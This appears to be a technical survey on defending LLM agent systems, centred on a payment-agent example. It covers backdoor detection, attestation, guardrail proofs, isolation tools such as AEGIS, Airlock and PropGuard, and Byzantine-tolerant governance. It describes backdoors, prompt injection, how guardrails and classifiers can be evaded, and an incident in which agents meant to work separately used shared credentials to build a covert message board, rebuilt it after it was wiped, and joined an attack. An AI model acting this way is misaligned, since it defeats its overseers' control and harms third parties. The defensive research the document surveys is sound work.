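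A tester may be able to detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier detected when a model was about to misbehave, using the model's internal activations. The classifier scored above 99% at distinguishing these cases from normal behaviour, where chance would be 50%. However, researchers had backdoored the models on purpose, and an attacker who knew about the classifier might train a backdoor to evade it.

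### Provenance, conduct or both

Microsoft and Nvidia advise confirming a model's origin before testing it because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves", as Help Net Security quotes their paper. Confirming the origin first also saves work. If the payment company's reviewers spend a month testing a file and then discover that it isn't the publisher's model, they may have to start again. Microsoft and Nvidia say that checks before deployment, including provenance checks, can't eliminate the risk, and they also recommend controls that a company can update faster than it can retrain a model, such as input filters and human oversight.

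There is also a case for checking behaviour alone. A bad payment loses the company money whichever model proposed it. If the controller could check every proposal completely, the digest would add little security. A company that uses a closed model through an API may have no digest to check. Checking a digest will also sometimes block a good model because its file format has changed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a related view by keeping the model outside the TCB.

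Checking behaviour alone works for a €40 payment to a listed account for an order that an employee has already confirmed. It works less well when the agent itself judges whether the goods arrived, because a backdoored model might behave correctly for a year and then confirm one large delivery that never arrived. The case for checking behaviour alone therefore depends on how much of that behaviour someone other than the model can check in time.

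The argument for combining attestation and testing is stronger for most agents. Testing gives reviewers a reason to approve one version, and attestation shows that the version they tested is the one now running. For models that keep learning, Nagaraj similarly recommends measuring their behaviour continuously and inspecting them directly at intervals.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A company can also attest that a check on behaviour is running. A guardrail is a program that inspects an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks those that break its rules. Users of somebody else's agent normally have to trust the developer's claim that a guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the developer to prove this without revealing the agent's private system prompt.

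The guardrail is public and forms part of a wrapper program inside a TEE. The TEE measures the wrapper when it starts, and the wrapper then loads the private agent and passes all inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each answer, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the answer:

`report = Sign( measurement of the wrapper, H(input, answer) )`

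The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and checks that it matches the reported one. Jin and colleagues tried changing the guardrail, the answer and the report, and the checks detected all 210 attempts.

The system was built for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Generating answers and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than without a trusted execution environment (TEE). Producing the report added about a tenth of a second. The larger server that the TEE required cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent.

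The report proves that the guardrail ran, but the guardrail may still make the wrong decision. Jin and colleagues measured two of them:

| Guardrail | Bad content it caught | Share of its warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, for unsafe content | 54% | 59% |
| Loki, for factual errors | 81% | 71% |

Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe content in this test, yet an agent could still carry a valid proof for every answer. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can practise against a private copy until they find harmful answers that it lets through. If the wrapper has a bug that lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only text, such as prompts, and warn against advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

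The proof also doesn't identify the models in this setup. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside API, and the wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through another service. The TEE measured the code that made those calls, but not the weights that produced the answers. A user who checks the proof still has to trust the second service to run the real Llama Guard 3.

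## Detecting deviation and isolating an agent

An agent can pass the hash check, run behind a guardrail and still do something harmful. The payment company then has to notice the harm, decide how far to restrict the agent and find out whether other agents have the same fault.

### Three baselines

An agent deviates when it breaks a stated rule, departs from its own past behavior or behaves differently from comparable agents. Suppose the payment agent proposes paying €4,700 to a supplier that usually receives about €1,800. The proposal breaks no rule, because the account is on the approved list and the amount is below the €5,000 cap, but it does depart from the agent's history. If the agents at other branches also paid this supplier about €4,700 this month, however, the proposal looks normal compared with their payments.

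| Baseline | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule | Any action outside the limits, from the first day | Harm within the limits, or in an area that nobody wrote a rule for |
| The agent's own history | A sudden change, even where no rule applies | A fault that was there from the start, or a slow change |
| Its peers | One agent that behaves differently from others in the same job | A fault that they all share |

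An attacker can shift the historical baseline gradually. If a dishonest supplier raises its invoices by 2% a week, no single week stands out, but the payments nearly triple in a year. Comparisons with history and peers also flag honest changes, such as a new supplier or a new branch in another country. They are better suited to starting an investigation than to blocking a payment automatically.

### AEGIS: checking actions against declared limits

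In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) use written limits as their baseline. Their system, AEGIS, monitors agents on supercomputers, where many users share storage and processors. It is meant to detect agents that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions. These agents still have their users' valid credentials, so they pass ordinary access checks.

Each agent has a profile that lists the files it may read, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may use, its time and memory limits, and the agents it may share data with. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task. On each machine, a monitor in the operating system records when the agent opens a file, moves data, makes a connection or starts a program. Every second, the monitor signs this record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares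 it with the profile. Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation because the signed record describes the agent's actions instead of its weights.

The verifier also looks for cooperation between agents. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, the verifier reports a possible hidden channel.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks:

- hidden instructions in a shared data file
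- instructions that another user's job left in a temporary folder on the same machine
- a compromised tool that returned instructions with its results
- two agents working together, one to collect data and the other to send it out

AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second interval. By then between 50 and 519 bytes had left the system, enough to hold a password but very little of a dataset. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The monitor's overhead was higher in stress tests that only opened or read files, where opening took 24% longer and reading took 28% longer.

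Six ordinary workflows, with 42 actions in total, produced no false alarms. That is a small sample. If the actions were independent, a false-alarm rate of 7% per action would still result in no false alarms about one time in 20.

Three simpler defences (network monitoring, file auditing and a strict sandbox) each caught two of the same four recorded attacks. A fourth, which analysed each agent separately, caught none. It is the most similar of these defences to a history baseline, so its result is a reason for caution about relying on that baseline alone.

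The controlled tests also show that the protection can be specific to the attacks tested. When Li and colleagues removed any one of four specialized checks, exactly one of the four attacks got through, so a fifth kind of attack might not match any of the checks. A minimal policy that only restricted file paths caught none of the four. One of the specialized checks searches for a list of known attack phrases, and AEGIS leaves it off by default. The paper presents declared limits as an alternative to such lists, but AEGIS caught only three of the four attacks without the list.

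For the payment agent, a system like AEGIS would detect an attempt to read the payroll folder or contact an unknown server, but not a wrong account number in a proposal that the profile allows. Li and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and they recommend that people review profiles where security matters most.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and attackers have poisoned the memories of two. A detector catches 95% of poisoned agents and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones:

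| | Poisoned | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Flagged, on average | 1.9 | 3.96 | 5.86 |

The detector flags about six agents, and only about a third of them are poisoned (1.9 / 5.86 = 32%). Healthy agents outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to one, so most alarms are false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Catching every poisoned agent would raise the share of correct alarms only to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 83%.

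If the detector checks the agents every working day with the same error rate, it raises about four false alarms a day, or 1,000 a year. Employees who investigate that many may stop taking them seriously.

A second check with the same error rates can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. About 96% of the agents that fail both checks are then poisoned. The second check adds little if both react to the same thing, such as an unusually large invoice.

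Shutting down all six agents after the first alarm would stop about four healthy ones. The company could instead start with a restriction that is easy to reverse and go further only if the evidence gets stronger.

### Degrees of isolation

Isolation means withdrawing some or all of an agent's permissions and connections so that it can't cause further effects. For the payment agent, the company could use these steps:

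| Step | What happens to the agent | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Review | It keeps working, but an employee approves every payment | A single weak alarm |
| Loss of selected permissions | It can read invoices and answer questions but can't propose payments | Doubt about one kind of action |
| Quarantine | It can't reach tools, other agents or the network, and investigators keep its memory intact | Strong evidence, or harm that could spread |
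| Shutdown | The company stops it and cancels its credentials | Confirmed compromise |
| Restoration | It returns with approved files, a clean memory and low limits that rise over time | The company has found and removed the cause |

AEGIS has a similar sequence. It slows the agent, removes its access to shared storage, suspends its job, and finally ends the job and cancels its credentials. Mobile network operators have a similar range of responses when an xApp fails its check.

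Before shutting down a deviating agent, engineers should save a copy of its memory and running state, or they may lose the evidence they need to find the cause.

Isolating agents also requires closing the channel they used to communicate. The paper on Airlock, a containment system described below, recounts an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately during a security evaluation but used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

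#### A shared vocabulary for an agent's status

Other components can avoid a quarantined agent only if they know it is quarantined. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for this information. A status server keeps a record for each agent and sends every change to dashboards and other software. The record includes one of five governance states: normal, sandboxed (reduced permissions), quarantined, policy violation or under review. "Under review" is stricter in ASP than in the table above because it suspends the agent until an operator decides.

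A human operator, or software acting for one, outranks a guardrail, and a guardrail outranks the agent. An operator can therefore clear a quarantine that a guardrail imposed, but the quarantined agent can't. Detection and decision can also be separate, with a monitoring agent placing a suspect agent under review and a coordinator then looking at other evidence before choosing quarantine, reduced permissions or a return to normal.

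ASP also detects agents that go silent. Each agent sends a signal, called a heartbeat, at an interval it has declared. If an agent declares a ten-second interval and the server receives nothing for 25 seconds, the server marks the agent as unreachable. A compromised agent can keep sending normal heartbeats, so the server shows other components' observations beside the agent's own report. The heartbeat rule also applies to monitoring agents. If one goes silent, Gosmar and colleagues suggest reducing the permissions of the agents it was watching until it returns.

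ASP is a version 0.1 draft that no standards body has endorsed. It only reports an agent's state, so the payment controller would have to look up that state before each payment and refuse to act for a quarantined agent.

#### Restoring an agent without restoring the fault

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that recovery can bring back the contamination. Replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious tool, and deleting the email that triggered an attack doesn't remove a false note already in the agent's memory. If the agent's credentials give access to the backups, an attacker can damage those too.

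The company therefore has to restore each part from a source the agent couldn't change. The weights, system prompt and tools come from the signed manifest. The memory comes from a copy made before the first bad entry, and the agent receives new credentials.

### Airlock: stopping the harm and keeping the service

By the time an alarm goes off, other agents may have read the faulty agent's output. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured this in a smart-home service with a corrupted lamp schedule. When the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users, the bad data had typically reached 15 of 81 tasks and caused seven wrong lamp commands. Blocking the schedule's source at that point prevented none of the 13 wrong commands still to come, because the assistant already had the schedule in its memory.

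Airlock keeps a record of which agent read which data. After an alarm, it follows the record forward from the bad output to every task that used it. It then offers two responses. A full quarantine pauses all the affected tasks and blocks their output. A selective cut looks for the cheapest set of restrictions that separates the bad data from the actions the operator wants to protect:

`minimize the total cost c(a) of the chosen restrictions a`

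`so that no path leads from the bad data to a protected action`

The cost of a restriction is an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. A restriction counts only if it can arrive before the action happens:

`current time + 50 ms + expected delay < earliest time of the action`

By default, Airlock expects a restriction to take effect after 400 milliseconds, so it wouldn't rely on one to stop a command due in 300 milliseconds. Work continues while Airlock calculates, so it may first impose broader temporary holds. It lifts the unnecessary holds only after every machine involved has confirmed the restrictions and the record contains no remaining path.

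Zhan and colleagues tested both responses with language-model agents that used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby. The agents controlled real lamps, posted announcements and answered users' questions. The researchers carried out 161 runs with six model set-ups. Some runs had no fault. In the rest, the researchers corrupted a booking either where the main planner read it or where a single room's agent did.

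Full quarantine and the selective cut both stopped every wrong lamp command and announcement after the alarm. When the main planner had read the corrupted booking, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the selective cut let the assistant answer five correctly. The sixth question was about the room with the corrupted booking.

A larger comparison used fixed programs in place of language models. It covered 54 runs with a fault:

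| Response | Runs with no harmful action after the alarm | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's direct output | 3 | 100% |
| Cut its future links to other agents | 12 | 100% |
| Stop its whole team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every later task in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 54 | 100% |

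The first three responses acted on the source or its team and missed other agents that had already read the bad data. The next two caught everything but stopped a lot of healthy work.

Airlock's selective cut has a less clear advantage over its full quarantine than the medians suggest. In 48 matched runs, the selective cut preserved only 4.3 percentage points more work, which could be chance. But when a faulty agent kept starting new tasks at the highest rate tested, the selective cut preserved 100% of the healthy work, compared with 54% for full quarantine. The selective cut also needed about twice as many control messages, so full quarantine is a sensible default for a small incident.

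A selective cut protects only the actions the operator has listed. In the smart-home service, the list covered lamp commands but not the assistant's replies, so in each run about 33 replies based on the bad schedule still reached users after a late alarm. If the payment agent gave an accountant a false account number, she might make the transfer herself. The company would need to treat such answers as protected actions too.

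Airlock also relies on the alarm to identify the right source, and it doesn't repair an agent's memory. When the alarm came late in the smart-home service, the assistant gave no correct answers under any of the tested responses to the alarm. At a larger scale, with 63 agents on 63 simulated sites, the central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only one of 22 runs avoided harmful actions after the alarm.

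### PropGuard: repairing the source

Isolating an agent leaves the damaged work in place. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair that work in *PropGuard*. Their system records each agent's messages, memory, tool results and answers in every round of a conversation, and the links between them. A small scoring program picks out suspicious answers. A language model trained for the purpose then explores the links around each one and decides when to stop. A second model judges which steps were harmful and where the harm started.

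PropGuard corrects only the source, for example by cleaning a memory entry or running a tool again. It then repeats the later steps in order, so the other agents work from the corrected information.

In one test, the researchers replaced the repair with simple removal of the suspicious material. The agents had a random pattern of connections. Each cell gives the share of agents the attack compromised, followed by the share of tasks in which the group resisted it:

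| Attack | No defence | Removal | Repair and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in prompts | 45.3% / 55.0% | 22.7% / 76.7% | 18.3% / 83.3% |
| Malicious tool results | 48.3% / 51.7% | 10.3% / 86.7% | 7.3% / 96.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 45.7% / 53.3% | 11.3% / 85.0% | 7.7% / 93.3% |

Removal accounted for most of the benefit. Repair improved on it in every case, but the size of that improvement is uncertain. The task percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per attack, which would mean repair saved four to six more tasks than removal alone. Across all four connection patterns and five kinds of attack, PropGuard left between 5% and 21% of agents compromised, compared with 23% to 56% without a defence.

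The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may differ for current models. Repeating the later steps can't reverse an action outside the system. For example, if the bank has already sent the money, PropGuard could correct the agents' records but not recover the payment.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* gives an example, with invented numbers, of harmful instructions spreading through two classes of agent. Within each class, an infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so the spread would die out. Links between the classes raise the overall growth factor to 1.092, so the number of infected agents grows by about 9% per round. A company might therefore stop such a spread by cutting only the links between two departments' agents, while each department keeps working. In the example, isolation and limits on what agents can store reduce the factor to 0.381.

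### Using the digest to find the cause

The digest in an agent's report helps the company decide where to look first.

A mismatch points to the individual machine. Someone may have altered its model file, or an engineer may have re-saved the file without telling the reviewers. The company can isolate that machine, compare the file with the approved copy and check who had access. It should also check other machines that received files from the same storage. Agents whose digests match don't have this particular fault.

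If the digest matches and the report is genuine, the agent is running the approved weights. The deviation then has three likely explanations: poisoned context, such as a false note in memory; a poisoned reference, where the weights already contained a backdoor when the reviewers signed them; or an accidental fault in the model.

Engineers can test these explanations with a copy of the agent that has no access to real tools. They give it the suspicious invoice in three set-ups, several times each because a model's output varies:

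1. The approved weights with the agent's saved memory, to confirm that the harmful proposal appears again.
2. The approved weights with a clean memory.
3. A model from another developer with the saved memory.

If the harm continues with a clean memory, the cause is probably in the weights, unless the invoice contains hidden instructions or someone has changed the system prompt or a tool. If the harm stops with a clean memory but the other developer's model also proposes the wrong account, the false note is enough to explain the harm.

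The result is ambiguous if the harm appears only when the approved weights are combined with the saved memory. The other model may be more careful, or the memory might contain a trigger for a backdoor in the approved weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a trigger and the hidden behaviour it activates are separate and can come from different people. In that case, deleting the trigger from memory would stop this incident but leave the backdoor in place.

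Distinguishing a poisoned reference from an ordinary fault is harder. A backdoor tends to respond to a narrow trigger and benefit somebody, for example by sending money to the same account each time. An ordinary fault is more likely to produce scattered errors, such as reading a 1 as a 7. The supplier's training records may show which it is, but the company can act before it knows, because every copy of the model has the same weights in either case.

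#### Recalling every agent with the same digest

Suppose 80 of the company's 200 agents run the model with the suspected backdoor. The detector has flagged one of them, perhaps because only that agent has received an invoice with the trigger. The other 79 look healthy and contain the same backdoor. The company therefore has to recall agents by digest and not by alarm:

1. It finds every agent whose latest report contains the digest and removes its permission to propose payments.
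2. Engineers run the three tests above.
3. If the fault is in the weights, the reviewers remove the digest from the signed list of approved models.
4. Employees use the payment log to check past payments that the model proposed.
5. The company looks for versions derived from the model, such as compressed copies. These have different digests, so it needs the manifests and training records to find them.

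The first step comes before the tests because a backdoor could activate elsewhere in the meantime. It should still be easy to reverse, because an attacker might plant a false note in one agent's memory to make the company recall a healthy model and stop 80 agents at once. The 120 agents with other digests can keep working because the company records the digest with each decision.

### Why identical agents fail together

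Companies sometimes have several agents check the same decision and take a majority vote. If each of three agents is wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is:

`3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003`

That is 0.03%, or about one invoice in 3,400. But if the three agents have the same weights and an invoice contains a backdoor's trigger, all three can propose the same wrong account. If that happened with 1% of invoices, the vote would be wrong 1% of the time, no better than a single agent.

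Hash checks make this problem more likely in one respect, because they ensure that every agent has the same model. Without them, some machines might be running an older version that lacked the backdoor.

Peer comparison can flag the wrong agent. If 79 agents with a poisoned model approve a fraudulent supplier and one with a different model refuses, the healthy agent is the outlier. An investigator who checks the digests first will see that the 79 agents run the same model and shouldn't count as 79 separate opinions.

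The company could use models from three developers, each with its own certified reference. This costs more, since the reviewers have to test three models, and it doesn't make the models' errors fully independent. The developers may have trained on the same poisoned web pages, and all three models read the same invoice with the same hidden instructions. A list of known supplier accounts is a cheaper second check, and it doesn't depend on a language model.

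#### Agreement when some servers lie

The company can also have several servers vote on whether to isolate an agent. If only one server decides, an attacker who takes it over can release a quarantined agent. Voting prevents this only if there are enough uncompromised servers to outvote the compromised ones.

If servers can crash but never lie, 2f + 1 servers can keep working after f failures. If f of them can behave in any way at all, including sending different answers to different servers, the usual requirement is:

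`n ≥ 3f + 1`

Computer scientists call such arbitrary behaviour a Byzantine fault. The bound is needed because f servers may never answer, so the others can wait for at most n − f votes. Any two groups of n − f servers have at least n − 2f members in common. This overlap must contain at least one honest server, because an honest server won't vote for two conflicting decisions. So n − 2f must be greater than f.

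To tolerate one dishonest server, the company needs four servers and three votes for each decision. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, and at most one of those is dishonest. With only three servers and two votes, two groups could share only the dishonest server, which could vote with one honest server to quarantine the agent and with the other to release it.

The bound has several assumptions:

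- No more than f servers are faulty at once.
- Servers can tell who sent each message.
- Nobody knows in advance how long a message may take, but messages between honest servers eventually arrive. If delivery were always prompt and servers signed their messages, fewer servers could be enough.
- Honest servers follow the same fixed rules, so the same information leads them to the same decision.

The first assumption fails if all four servers run the same poisoned model, because one trigger can then corrupt them all, or if one administrator's password opens all four. The fourth assumption fits language models poorly, since two honest copies can answer the same question differently. It makes more sense to run small programs with fixed rules and give the servers different administrators. Even then, the vote ensures only that the honest servers agree, and they can all make the same mistake if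 they receive the same false evidence.

### Who may order isolation if the authority is compromised

In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) study a compromised authority, starting from SAGA, a system in which a central service called the Provider registers agents and decides which ones may contact each other. An attacker who controls the Provider can silently discard an owner's request to revoke an agent. The owner may then believe the agent is isolated while it continues to work.

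Laws and colleagues compare several defences by how many requests the system can still handle:

| Defence | How it works | Throughput compared with SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine replication | Several servers must agree on every operation | About 1% |
| Monitoring | The operator checks network, machine and database logs | About 95% |
| Auditing | Agents send test requests and check the answers | About 85% |

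Replication prevents a false decision as long as enough servers are honest. Monitoring and auditing are much faster, but they detect a dishonest Provider only after it has acted and don't cover every class of attack. The researchers also combine the methods, using the slow, replicated servers only for the most sensitive agents. In the best case, this doubled the response time compared with SAGA.

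The payment company issues few isolation orders, so it could use replicated servers for those orders and faster ones for everything else. It could also audit the authority by occasionally revoking a dummy agent and checking whether the dummy can still connect.

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose a system for agents with different owners, in which agents write the working rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge violations. If the people don't respond to a warning, the software automatically freezes the suspect activity. This could protect the payment company over a weekend, but an attacker who could fake a warning could also use the freeze to stop payments.

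Stopping an agent by mistake usually harms the company less than releasing a compromised one, so the company can make agents easier to suspend than to restore. The controller, a guardrail or any employee on duty could suspend the payment agent for a few hours, but two employees with separate keys would have to approve restoring it. Under ASP's ranking, a single compromised operator account could clear every quarantine, so the company would have to add the two-person requirement itself.

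The controller should also be able to refuse payments without asking the central authority. If the authority discards an isolation order, an employee can then block the agent directly at the controller. Short-lived credentials help when the authority stops working. A compromised authority could keep renewing them, so each renewal should also need a signature from a second server under different management. If the attacker controls both servers and the controller, the bank's limit on large transfers still applies.
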